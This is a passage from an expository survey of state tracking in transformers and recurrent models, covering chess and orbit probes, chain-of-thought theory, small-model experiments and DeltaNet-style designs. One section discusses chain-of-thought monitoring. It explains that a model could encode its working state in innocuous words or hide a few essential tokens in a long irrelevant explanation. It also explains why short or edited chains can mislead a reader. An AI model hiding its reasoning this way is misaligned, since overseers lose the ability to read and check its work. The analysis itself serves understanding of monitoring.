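The study also questions how much the board decoded by a probe influences the model's moves. Choosing moves to confuse the probe was a weak attack. When it did provoke illegal moves from the Lichess model, only 19% of them would have been legal on the decoded board, so the probe's errors don't explain most of these illegal moves. Training a model to report the board while it learned to predict moves also made almost no difference to soundness.

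These findings seem to conflict with the Othello experiments, in which editing the model's internal representation of the board changed its moves. But the chess probes read only the last layer, and the main evidence that the model's predictions are independent of the board representation is that the probe and the move predictor use nearly perpendicular directions in that layer. A model could use the board to work out legal moves in its middle layers, and its predictions would then no longer depend on how the last layer represents the board. The successful Othello edits began in the middle of the network and continued through the later layers. The chess study shows that a readable board doesn't guarantee legal moves, but it provides weaker evidence that the models don't use the board at all.

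### Orbits without gravity

Physics allows a different kind of test, because a model can predict motion well without having learned the laws that explain it. Kepler described the shape and timing of planetary orbits, and Newton later explained them with a force proportional to the product of two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Someone who knew only Kepler's description could still predict the rest of an orbit accurately.

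In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on planetary orbits and tested which of these two kinds of knowledge it had acquired. Their method, the inductive bias probe, examines how a model extrapolates when it learns a new task from little data. They fine-tuned the orbit model on a few examples to predict the force on the planet at each point. A model that already used Newton's laws should learn this task easily and extend the right formula to new cases.

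The model predicted orbits very accurately, but its predicted forces did not follow Newton's law. The researchers then used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit those forces, and the law it found made no physical sense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the failure persists in a model the size of GPT-2 trained on up to 20 billion tokens, and says the reason is unclear.

This definition of a world model is more demanding than the others, since a model can represent every planet's position correctly and still not meet it. It also depends on what the researchers decide the model should have learned. The shape of an ellipse contains a lot of information about a planet's future motion, so a network that stores this shape has learned something real about orbits, even though the shape would help little with a new kind of force. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* raises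 this point by asking what the model is biased towards, if not the known laws.

### Was depth the cause?

The experiments give little support for the idea that the limits on transformers explain all these failures. Those limits could cause such failures, since a model that can't track state can't treat two routes to the same state alike.

The two Othello models both have eight layers, but only one passed almost perfectly. Two of the taxi models also share a 48-layer design, but their compression scores were 0.05 and 0.50. Depth can't explain the difference within either pair, but training data can. The better model in each pair was trained on random sequences, but it also saw more sequences than the other model, about 180 times as many for Othello, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of the kind of data from that of the amount.

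The taxi routes had fewer than 100 directions, so a scan would take seven rounds, or 33 layers by Merrill and Sabharwal's conservative count. Width could be an obstacle, because Liu and colleagues' general construction for 4,580 intersections needs 9,162 numbers at each position, and these models have 1,600. But a probe could read the current intersection from the last layer of the random-walk model 99% of the time. That model had enough layers to compute its location on ordinary routes, but it still didn't treat different routes to the same place consistently.

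The seating puzzles rule out the explanation more clearly. The language models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the limit on a single pass doesn't apply. The task also requires only write-once state tracking, the lowest of the four levels, because each statement permanently excludes some arrangements.

Chess is less clear, because Balogh and Jelasity name each move only by its starting and ending squares. Merrill and colleagues used the same notation to encode S5, so some legal games are as hard as any state tracking can be. But the adversary looked one reply ahead for moves that might cause an error, rather than searching for such games. It had more difficulty causing errors in models trained on larger datasets, although these models still had 12 layers. For the orbits, Newton's formula takes only a few multiplications and a division once the masses and distances are known,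 and both operations are in TC0.

None of this shows that depth was irrelevant. To find out whether it mattered, researchers would have to keep the data and training objective fixed, vary the number of layers, and see whether failures start at longer sequences in deeper models. Merrill and Sabharwal's experiment with A5 used this design, but the tests on maps and games did not.

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* gives evidence that the training objective also matters when depth is fixed. It compares six-layer transformers that learned to find routes through small networks by predicting either only the next step or up to four steps ahead. For routes with the same goal and next position, predicting up to four steps raised the similarity between a model's internal vectors from 0.29 to 0.44 on random networks and from 0.22 to 0.32 on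 networks that resembled city streets. Part of the increase on random networks was a general rise in similarity, since the baseline rose from 0.01 to 0.08. The baseline on the street-like networks stayed at 0.03.

This partly supports the view of Alaswad and colleagues that ordinary next-token training is a poor way to learn a consistent state. But training a model to predict further ahead can introduce other errors. In one example, a simple linear model was trained on data with only two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. Training it to predict two steps ahead also strengthened a direct connection from A to D, which did not exist, because C and D both lead to E. Training a model to treat histories with a shared future alike can therefore also lead it to learn streets that do not exist.

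## What chain of thought adds

A transformer that writes intermediate results before it answers is not bound by the depth limit of a single pass. When it writes a result from its top layer as a token, the next pass reads that token at the bottom and can use every layer again. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the result's depth to zero. A model with 32 layers that writes 100 tokens can carry out a calculation 3,200 layers deep, provided that the information each pass needs from the top layer of the previous one fits into a token.

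### One written state per update

An automaton's state always fits in one token, because there are only finitely many states and each can have its own. The table below adds a fifth swap, between Ben and Dev, to the opening example and shows what a model would write.

| Pass | Line the model has just written | Event it looks up | New line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, Ben, Cara, Dev, Eve | Ann and Cara swap | Cara, Ben, Ann, Dev, Eve |
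| 2 | Cara, Ben, Ann, Dev, Eve | Ben and Eve swap | Cara, Eve, Ann, Dev, Ben |
| 3 | Cara, Eve, Ann, Dev, Ben | Cara and Dev swap | Dev, Eve, Ann, Cara, Ben |
| 4 | Dev, Eve, Ann, Cara, Ben | Ann and Eve swap | Dev, Ann, Eve, Cara, Ben |
| 5 | Dev, Ann, Eve, Cara, Ben | Ben and Dev swap | Ben, Ann, Eve, Cara, Dev |

Each pass does at most one swap, so the five-thousandth line would need no more layers than the first. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that for any given automaton, a single transformer can simulate it this way at every input length.

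The hard part of their construction is finding the right event. To write line three, the model must retrieve event three, but the events are not numbered. An attention head can represent a position as a fraction. At the third event, a head that attends evenly to a marker at the start and the two earlier events gives the marker a weight of 1/3. At the third line, a head that attends evenly to the marker and the two lines already written also gives it 1/3. The model then turns each fraction *x* into the vector (*x*, 1, −*x*, −1), scaled to length one, and scores each event by the dot product of its vector and the new line's vector. The product is 1 when the fractions are equal and smaller otherwise. For line three, events 2, 3 and 4 score 0.990, 1 and 0.997.

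These gaps shrink quickly. At the thousandth line, the right event's score is only about 5 × 10^−13 higher than its neighbour's. The proof therefore assumes averaging hard attention, which picks the highest score however small the gap, and also assumes that a layer can normalize part of a vector separately from the rest. Merrill and Sabharwal add that the proof doesn't show that training will find this solution.

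Chain of thought helps with far more than simulating automata. Li, Liu and colleagues let each written token hold the output of one gate, so a model that writes *T* tokens can simulate any circuit with *T* gates. Their position encodings contain the circuit's wiring, so each input length needs its own model. Merrill and Sabharwal use one model for all input lengths, and each token it writes simulates one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of such results, notes that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the chain's length is unlimited.

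| Tokens written for an input of length *n* | What fixed-depth transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or a constant number | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to *n* | Every automaton, and anything a Turing machine does in a time proportional to *n* |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

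Li, Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers on S5 with and without a chain of thought. Without one, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. They also trained some models with the partial results as labels next to the input, rather than as text the model could read back. These models received the same information in training but still failed, so the chain's advantage doesn't come only from the extra labels.

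### How long the chain has to be

Li, Liu and colleagues explain why a logarithmic number of *tokens* is not enough for S5 (the second row of the table), even though a logarithmic number of *layers* is. Suppose a model writes 20 tokens, each of them 0 or 1. There are about a million possible chains, and a circuit can try all of them at once. For each candidate, it checks at every position whether the model would have written that token after the ones before it. These checks can run in parallel because the candidate already supplies all the tokens. One chain passes every check, and the circuit uses its answer. With a number of tokens proportional to log *n*, the number of candidates is polynomial in *n*, so the procedure stays in TC0. An extra layer passes on more information than an extra written token, because it produces a new vector at every position and the token carries only a few bits.

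If TC0 and NC1 differ, the chain for S5 has to grow faster than log *n*, and a length of about *n* is enough. Little is certain about the lengths in between. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum chain lengths for several algorithmic problems, tight up to logarithmic factors. The paper was motivated by the fact that transformers seem to need chains in practice even for parity and multiplication, which are in TC0. For parity, the minimum is proportional to *n* when each attention head picks a single position, but a model whose heads can average doesn't need a chain in principle.

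No bound of this kind exists for ordinary attention. He and colleagues conjecture that a log-precision transformer needs a chain of at least order *n*/log *n* for A5. This seems slightly too strong if the network's width may grow polynomially with *n*. Such a network can store the combined effect of every possible block of log *n* updates in one table and use a second table to combine log *n* of the results, so each written token would advance the state by (log *n*)² updates. For 1,000 updates, about ten tokens would be enough, but the first table would need 60^10 rows, which makes the method impractical.

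### Why dots don't help

Replacing a meaningful chain of thought with a row of dots adds width but not depth, as with any other blank tokens. The dots are the same for every question, so the model doesn't need the output of one pass to supply the next dot, and it can process a thousand of them in parallel with the question.

Blank tokens, such as dots, can help with calculations that are wide but shallow. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) assigns one blank token to each gate and each wire of a circuit, and uses two transformer layers to carry out each layer of the circuit. With constant precision and polynomially many blank tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in AC0, while without the blanks they can't solve all of them. Composing a long sequence from S5 isn't shallow in this sense if the conjecture is true. Li, Liu and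 colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why, in an earlier experiment, a model told to write only dots did no better than one that answered at once.

### Three theorems about a model that already exists

The results so far show that some transformer with a chain can do a task. He and colleagues ask what a particular trained model can do without the content of its chain. They compare it with the task's ceiling, the best accuracy of any shallow circuit on inputs from a given distribution:

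ceiling_n(*d*, *s*) = the highest Pr[*C*(*x*) = *y*(*x*)] over circuits *C* of depth at most *d* and size at most *n*^*s*

Here *y*(*x*) is the right answer for input *x*, and the circuit may use random bits. The ceiling determines how serial a task is. Every shallow method fails on a fixed share of inputs if the ceiling stays a fixed distance below 1, as it does for random S5 sequences under the conjecture. He and colleagues call a task maximally serial if the ceiling falls to the guessing rate, as it does for random A5 sequences. Any procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times is itself a shallow circuit, and three theorems follow from this.

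A model's accuracy can't exceed the single-pass ceiling unless its answer depends on the chain it wrote. If we replace the chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as dots, random tokens or the question repeated, the passes that wrote the chain no longer affect the answer. The answer then has the same distribution as if the model had started from the replacement text and run once.

**Depth.** No shallow procedure can exactly reproduce the distribution of chains written by a model that beats the accuracy ceiling. He et al. measure the distance between the procedure's chains and the model's as the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of chains, averaged over inputs. This distance is at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling. For a model that is always right on long A5 sequences, it is at least about 59/60, so the procedure's chains would almost never resemble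 the model's.

The model produces its answer in one pass after the chain ends, so a shallow circuit given the question and the finished chain can be right at least as often as the model.

The theorems hold however the network is trained, because they concern only what a fixed network can compute. Like the impossibility theorem, they don't give the input length at which a particular network must start to fail without chain of thought.

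### Small models on A5

He and colleagues tested the theorems on small transformers with 2, 4 or 8 layers, trained from scratch on random sequences of group elements. Models that learned to write every running product had an accuracy of 1.000 on A5 at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the chain with dots, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, about the 1/60 (0.0167) expected from guessing. They also trained models briefly on chains and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer. At length 32, these models had an accuracy of 0.709 to 0.804 with their chains and 0.014 to 0.019 without them.

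These drops match the prediction but are weak evidence for the theory, because the models also fell to the guessing rate on addition modulo 60, where the theorem places no limit on accuracy. If a model has always read its answer from a chain, its training has not required it to learn another method.

Models trained to answer without a chain of thought are a better test, since they had to learn to compute the answer in one pass. Their training labels gave the correct running product at every position. At length 128, they solved addition modulo 60 but were at chance on A5. On the group that combines even rearrangements of four objects with a counter modulo 5, they were right a quarter of the time, the accuracy expected from counting and then guessing. An exact shallow solution exists for that group too, but the models didn't learn it.

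The researchers also measured how far into a sequence a model without a chain stays at least 90% accurate on the running product. On A5, this tracked prefix levelled off at a value that depended on the number of layers:

| Layers (*L*) | Tracked prefix | Step by step, one update per layer | Scan in pairs, one round per layer (2^*L*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | About 30 | 4 | 16 |
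| 8 | About 110 | 8 | 256 |

The models clearly didn't process one update per layer. The two smaller ones tracked about twice as many elements as a pairwise scan would, so at least some of their layers must combine more than two blocks at once. They can do this because each layer has eight attention heads and can fetch several blocks. The largest model fell well short of the 256 elements that a pairwise scan would reach. Each doubling of the number of layers, *L*, nearly quadrupled the length of the prefix tracked, so 2*L*² fits the three values better than *L* or 2^*L*.

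Three points are too few to establish a formula, and the last value may be too low because the comparison used sequences of at most 128 elements. It left out length 256, where training was too short even for the easier groups, so it could not detect whether a model could track 200 elements. The number of layers needed to double the trackable length also differs between studies. Here, going from 30 to 110 elements took about two layers per doubling, while the A5 experiments in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* needed almost five.

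Another experiment tested whether the models could use shorter chains by writing only every *k*-th running product. A four-layer model solved the task when it wrote every product, but stayed at chance when it had to multiply in two elements per written step. He and colleagues present this as evidence that a chain helps only when its length grows with the input. But a chain half as long as the input also grows with it, and a four-layer model that can track 30 elements in one pass has enough layers to combine two. The failure must lie in training. The multiplication table for two elements per step has 216,000 entries, compared with 3,600 for one, and the chain doesn't show the intermediate product.

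### Larger models and mathematics problems

To test four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on A5, He and colleagues described the problem in words. An object has 60 possible orientations, and the prompt lists a series of rotations, with a lookup table showing where each rotation takes each orientation. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens before answering. The table shows the largest model's accuracy on 200 problems at each sequence length.

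| Rotations | A5, own chain | A5, dots instead | Modulo 60, own chain | Modulo 60, dots instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The chain clearly matters to these models, but the theorem doesn't explain the difference. A two-layer model trained on A5 can track eight elements in one pass, so a shortage of layers is unlikely to be why a 32-billion-parameter model fails at four. Without the chain, the models do just as poorly on addition modulo 60, although a shallow circuit can solve that problem. He and colleagues had expected almost no drop there and report that they were wrong. The models seem to work through the rotations one at a time whether or not a shortcut exists. The 2,048-token limit may also partly explain why accuracy falls on longer sequences.

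They ran similar tests on mathematics problems from MATH-500 and from two years of AIME, an American competition, with Qwen3-32B and three smaller DeepSeek models. Replacing the chain with dots lowered accuracy by 0.52 to 0.60 on MATH-500, and by 0.82 and 0.69 on the two AIME sets. With dots, the models still solved between 13% and 33% of the MATH-500 problems, and the largest model solved the highest share.

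The drops show that these models relied on their chains, but not that every transformer would have to, because the ceiling of these benchmarks is unknown. The definition of a serial task also requires inputs of growing length, which a fixed set of 500 problems lacks. The other edits are easier to interpret. When Qwen3-32B kept only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of its chain on the 2024 AIME, it solved 13%, 33% and 60% of the problems. The kept part already contained the right answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 0.045 for all four models. The order may still have mattered while the model was writing, because the shuffle came only after some sentence had stated the answer.

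### Neurons that stand for states

If each pass only has to turn one written state into the next, the network should contain something like the automaton's transition function. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for this function in transformers trained to write out the states of A5 and the two solvable groups of the same size.

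They first checked whether the models use the written states. They divided each group's elements into subsets, trained a model on sequences drawn from a single subset, and tested it on sequences that mixed subsets. A shortcut based on the input alone should fail this test. The transformers with a chain of thought remained accurate on all three groups. An LSTM did not, though it had done equally well on familiar sequences.

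Zhang and colleagues then used activation patching to find the parts of the network that determine the next state. Feedforward networks mattered more than attention heads, and the important ones were the first-layer network at the position of the next input element and the late-layer networks at the last written state. A feedforward network's output is a sum of vectors, one for each neuron, weighted by that neuron's activation. They grouped prompts by the state they lead to and identified the neurons that raise the probability of each state's token. Prompts that lead to the same state activated nearly the same neurons, and these differed from the neurons activated for other states. Scores for both properties were close to 100%.

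Nobody has found an update rule like this one in Othello-GPT, although here the model keeps the state in its text, so the network only has to supply the rule. The neuron scores are less surprising than they look because each state has its own token. Any accurate model has to raise the probability of the right token, and the neurons that do so will look like neurons for that state. The patching results and the test on mixed sequences are stronger evidence.

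Zhang and colleagues also describe the learned algorithm as robust to skipped steps, noise and longer sequences. But Ebrahimi and colleagues found that their transformers stayed close to chance at twice the training length, even when the models wrote out the states.

### When rewards produce written steps

The models in these experiments learned from example chains of thought. Developers also train language models with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct final answer regardless of the text before it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) examines when this training leads a model to write useful steps.

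In their task, the prompt lists the links of two separate chains of *n* points in an arbitrary order, followed by a starting point. The model has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. They prove by a reduction from S5 that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth transformer can do this reliably in one step for every *n*. A one-layer transformer can do it by writing the points one after another. But the reward doesn't require this efficient method, so a model could move back and forth along the right chain for thousands of steps and still receive full reward when it reached the end.

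The analysis starts from a model that slightly prefers to move forward but sometimes jumps to a distant point or to the other chain. After such a jump, both ends are equally likely, so if *h* is the probability of at least one jump,

Pr[right end] = (1 − *h*) · Pr[right end, given no jump] + *h*/2

Suppose the model has a 10% chance of jumping at each step and otherwise moves forward. Starting three steps from the end, it is right 86% of the time, and reducing the chance of a jump to 9% raises this to 88%. Starting 100 steps from the end, the same reduction raises accuracy from 50.001% to 50.004%, which the rewards would hardly reflect.

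Ran-Milo and colleagues prove a precise version of this for a simplified one-layer model. If a fixed share of the training problems start within a constant distance of the end, the model learns to step forward within a training time polynomial in *n*, and the skill carries over to starting points at any distance. If every problem needs a number of steps proportional to *n*, the model's behaviour hardly changes for a training time exponential in *n*. The first result also requires the remaining training problems to start far from the end, though they think this condition is needed only for their proof.

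Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general language model, showed a similar pattern on systems of arithmetic equations. After training only on problems at difficulty 15, it solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. After training on an even mix of difficulties 1 to 15, it solved 96.2%, and a mix of 1 to 10 still gave 91.6%. Training only on very easy problems didn't work either. Training on hard problems alone failed less severely than the theorem describes, perhaps because the model had already learned a good deal from text. In a version of the task with a single chain of dependent variables, another language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as following the natural step-by-step procedure.

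### What a reader of the chain can conclude

When a task is serial and the input is too long for a single pass, the model has to put its working into the text. Someone monitoring the reasoning can then be sure that the text contains information the answer depends on. But He and colleagues stress that their theorems don't require the chain to be faithful or readable by people. A model could use a different ordinary word for each of the 120 arrangements of the five rooms, such as "meanwhile" for one and "perhaps" for another. It would track the rooms equally well, and all three theorems would still hold. Text that a shallow circuit could produce from the rest of the chain adds nothing to the bound, so a few essential tokens could be hidden in a long explanation that has no effect on the answer.

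A short or uninformative chain doesn't show that the model did little computation. The eight-layer models tracked state over sequences of about 110 elements of A5 without writing any intermediate steps, and large language models have many more layers. The theorems guarantee a need for written steps only beyond some sequence length, and nobody knows that length for any large model.

Editing a chain can also mislead. He et al. construct two models that write identical chains and always answer correctly. One answers with the most frequent token in its chain, while the other first checks that the tokens are in the right order and gives a fixed answer if they aren't. Shuffling the chain leaves the first model's accuracy at 100% but reduces the second's almost to chance, although both shuffled chains contain the same information. If a model is still accurate after an edit, the question and the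 remaining text were enough to give the answer. If accuracy falls, the model may just be unable to read unfamiliar text.

Checking a complete chain is easier than writing one. In the trace of the five rooms, each line follows from the previous line and one event, so a single pass can check all the lines in parallel. If a chain skips many serial steps, a one-pass checker can't verify the result without computing those steps itself. The same limit applies to process reward models, which score a language model's reasoning step by step.

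Some newer designs feed a vector back into the model instead of a written token, so these steps leave no text to read. A vector can carry much more information than a token, so such a model might need fewer passes, but on a serial task the number of passes still has to grow with the input's length.

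## Recurrent designs built to track state

Recurrent networks such as the LSTM can simulate any automaton without writing the state out as text, but they are slow to train on long texts. Linear recurrent models can process a long text in parallel because their update is linear. The best-known early examples are the state-space models S4 and Mamba. The design that lets them train in parallel also prevents them from doing the hardest kinds of state tracking. Later designs can do these with little loss of training efficiency.

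### Why recurrence is not enough

A layer of a linear recurrent model updates its state by

*h*_t = *A*_t *h*_{t−1} + *b*_t

where the matrix *A*_t and the vector *b*_t may depend on the token at position *t*. An LSTM also applies a non-linear function to the old state at every step. Without such a function, we can unroll the formula. Starting from a state of zeros, the state after three tokens is

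*h*_3 = *A*_3 *A*_2 *b*_1 + *A*_3 *b*_2 + *b*_3

Each token contributes one term, which is its vector multiplied by the matrices of all later tokens. A computer can calculate the terms in parallel and then add them, so only the matrix products might need sequential work.

Even these products are easy to compute in S4 and Mamba. S4 uses the same matrix for every token, so each product is a power of that matrix. Mamba's matrix depends on the token but is diagonal, so each entry of the state has its own multiplier and the products only require multiplying ordinary numbers. Merrill and colleagues prove that TC0 circuits can compute both kinds of product with log precision. This places S4 and Mamba in TC0, like transformers. If TC0 and NC1 differ, they can't solve the S5 word problem at every length. An earlier paper claimed that linear state-space models could simulate any recurrent network,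 but its proof needed infinitely many layers.

The state of a Mamba layer can still depend on the order of the tokens. If a token sets an entry's multiplier to 0 and adds a new value, the new value replaces the old one, so the entry works as a memory cell. But a diagonal matrix can't move a value from one entry of the state to another, as a swap requires.

Merrill and colleagues also trained small models on their three groups of 60 elements, labeling every position with the correct running product. They looked for the fewest layers a model needed to get more than 90% of test sequences entirely right. An ordinary recurrent network needed only one layer for all three groups, however long the sequences were. For the two groups in which order matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba all needed more layers as the sequences grew. S4 and Mamba never needed more layers than the transformer and often needed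 fewer, so their recurrence helped a little.

One of those two groups is solvable, so the theorem doesn't explain why these models needed more layers for it. The models may be unable to express a constant-depth solution, or training may fail to find one.

### A matrix that swaps two items

The simplest repair is to let each token determine its own matrix, with no restriction on the matrix's form. Merrill and colleagues prove that one such layer can simulate every automaton, and a single layer also learned all three groups. Training can still run in parallel because matrix multiplication is associative, so a scan can combine the matrices in a logarithmic number of rounds. The drawback is that each combination requires a lot of computation, almost 900,000 multiplications for two 96-by-96 matrices.

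DeltaNet and its successor, Gated DeltaNet, use much cheaper matrices that change the state in only one direction. In Gated DeltaNet, the state is a matrix *S* that stores values under keys:

*S*_t = α_t (*I* − β_t *k*_t *k*_tᵀ) *S*_{t−1} + β_t *k*_t *v*_tᵀ

Here *I* is the identity matrix, *k*_t is a key of length one and *v*_t is the value to store under it. The number β_t sets how strongly the layer writes, and α_t, between 0 and 1, lets the whole memory fade. If α_t and β_t are both 1, the layer replaces whatever it held under *k*_t with *v*_t.

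The matrix in brackets leaves every vector at right angles to *k* unchanged. It multiplies *k* itself by 1 − β, since

(*I* − β*kk*ᵀ)*k* = *k* − β*k*(*k*ᵀ*k*) = (1 − β)*k*

These two factors, 1 and 1 − β, are the eigenvalues of the matrix. The usual version of Gated DeltaNet keeps β between 0 and 1, so neither factor is negative. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proposed letting β go up to 2. When β is 2, the second factor is −1 and the matrix is a reflection, which reverses *k* and leaves vectors at right angles to it unchanged.

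A reflection can swap two items. Take *k* = (1, −1)/√2 and a state with the entries 1 and 0:

| β | Eigenvalue 1 − β | New first entry | New second entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

When β is at most 1, the matrix can only mix the two entries, and at β = 1 it makes them equal, so nothing can recover which was which. When β = 2, it swaps them exactly. To track the five rooms, a layer can give each person a row of *S* that holds a code for their room. For the event "Ann and Cara swap rooms", the layer sets *k* to 1/√2 for Ann, −1/√2 for Cara and 0 for the others, and writes nothing new. One layer can follow any number of swaps this way.

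Applying such a matrix to a vector with 96 entries takes about 200 multiplications, compared with 9,216 for an unrestricted matrix. In these designs, the product of the matrices over a chunk of *C* tokens is a diagonal matrix plus a correction of rank at most *C*. The product therefore stays compact over short chunks, and training can process one chunk at a time without multiplying unrestricted matrices. *Semidirect Fourier Delta Attention* (Zhang, 2026) gives explicit formulas for combining the matrices.

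### Parity with a single number

The light switch shows why the sign matters. Suppose the state is one number *h*, which starts at 0. The symbol 0 leaves it alone, and the symbol 1 changes it to *ah* + 1. Three choices of the multiplier *a* give these states on a string of 1s:

| Number of 1s read | *a* = −1 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.75 | 3 |
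| 4 | 0 | 1.875 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.998 | 10 |

With *a* = −1, the state alternates like the switch. With *a* = 0.5, it approaches 2, so after enough symbols the model can't distinguish odd counts from even ones. With *a* = 1, it counts the symbols, but the count needs more and more bits, and another part of the network has to compute whether the count is odd. Grazzi and colleagues prove more generally that if all the eigenvalues are non-negative real numbers, no linear recurrent model with finite precision and a fixed number of layers can compute parity at every length.

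The models were trained on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested on sequences of 40 to 256. Each score below is the best of three runs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second task is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around.

| Model | Eigenvalues | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | – | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
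| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

Mamba gained less on the second task because a diagonal matrix of real numbers can't count modulo 3. Repeatedly multiplying a state by the same real number makes it settle, grow or alternate between two values, but counting modulo 3 requires a cycle of three values. A rotation by a third of a turn produces that cycle, and two reflections in a row make a rotation.

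### Several reflections per token

Two swaps can move three people round in a cycle, and an arbitrary rearrangement of five people takes up to four. A layer that applies such a rearrangement in a single step therefore needs up to four reflections, one for each swap. *DeltaProduct* (2025) provides them by updating the memory several times per token. With one update per token it is DeltaNet, and with more it comes closer to an unrestricted matrix. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of reflections.

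Grazzi and colleagues had already shown that one layer can simulate any automaton whose updates can all be undone, if it multiplies enough reflections per token. Their proof uses more layers for automata with overwrites, because it splits them into a cascade using the Krohn–Rhodes theorem. In the worst case, the number of layers is exponential in the number of states, but it doesn't depend on input length.

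Their experiments on S5 show how much the format of the updates matters. When every update was a swap or no change, a single layer of DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned the task fully, while five layers with the usual eigenvalue range remained accurate only slightly beyond the training length of 32. When each token could be any of the 120 permutations, no model could get whole sequences right, even at length 30. When each permutation was spread over four tokens, five layers with negative eigenvalues stayed accurate up to about 50 permutations. This is encouraging for ordinary text, which usually takes several tokens to describe one change.

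### What rounding changes

The proof that non-negative eigenvalues rule out parity assumes exact multiplication. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* shows that the result can fail when a model rounds its numbers. The paper constructs a Gated DeltaNet with non-negative eigenvalues that can distinguish even-length strings from odd-length ones, which is equivalent to computing parity on strings of 1s.

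A small example shows how rounding can have this effect. Take β = 0.8 and the same *k* as before, so that the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.2. Each new entry is 0.6 times its own old value plus 0.4 times the other one. Start from 2 and 1, and round every product to the nearest whole number before adding:

| Step | Exact arithmetic | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| 1 | 1.6, 1.4 | 1, 2 |
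| 2 | 1.52, 1.48 | 2, 1 |
| 3 | 1.504, 1.496 | 1, 2 |

In exact arithmetic, the difference between the entries shrinks to a fifth at each step. With rounding, the entries trade places forever.

A mechanism of this kind depends on exactly how the arithmetic is done. A scan multiplies the matrices together before applying them to the state, so it rounds at different points and may not produce the same alternation. The proof that Mamba is in TC0 has a related gap, because it covers the unrolled formula and assumes that step-by-step updating gives the same result despite rounding. Grazzi and colleagues found that models with the usual eigenvalues scored about zero on parity, so training doesn't reliably find a solution based on rounding. But *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that such models did learn the solvable tasks in its benchmark.

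These results show that Gated DeltaNet's ability to track state depends on the range of β. With fixed precision and β up to 1, it can simulate every aperiodic automaton, using one layer per memory cell. It can also simulate some automata that count. With β up to 2, it can simulate every automaton. Adding attention to the version with β up to 2 can't extend its finite state tracking, but it helps with a different weakness.

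### Adding attention back

A recurrent layer has a fixed-size memory, so it can't hold every item of a list that grows without limit. Attention can look up any earlier token, so hybrid models mix the two kinds of layer.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid model with seven billion weights, designed for comparison with Olmo 3, a transformer of about the same size. Three of every four layers are Gated DeltaNet layers with negative eigenvalues, and the fourth uses attention. The Gated DeltaNet layers replace the Olmo 3 layers that attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens. Other large hybrids, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, keep the usual range of eigenvalues.

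Combining recurrent layers with attention helps on a task based on program code. The input lists *n* bits, gives five variables that each hold a position in the list, and then repeatedly swaps the values of two variables. The model must report the bit at the position that the first variable ends up holding. A hybrid can follow the swaps with its recurrent layers and then look up the bit with attention. A transformer alone can't follow the swaps at every length if TC0 and NC1 differ, and a recurrent network alone can't store the whole list in its fixed-size state.

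Merrill, Li and colleagues also prove that hybrids can solve every problem in NC1 if they have enough blank tokens as working space. In the proof, which uses Barrington's construction, the attention layers turn the input into a list of permutations of five objects, and the recurrent layers compose these permutations.

Small models trained on code-like tasks behaved as predicted. With negative eigenvalues, both the recurrent model and the hybrid were nearly perfect at tracking variables through up to 128 updates, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly. Without negative eigenvalues, the recurrent model scored 22% at 128 updates, close to the 20% expected by chance, and the hybrid scored 36%. On looking up one of 128 bits, the recurrent model reached only 68%, where chance is 50%. Only the hybrid with negative eigenvalues stayed nearly perfect on the task that combined tracking and lookup.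 These models were trained for these tasks, so their scores don't measure how well the seven-billion-weight model tracks state after learning from ordinary text.

### What parallel training costs

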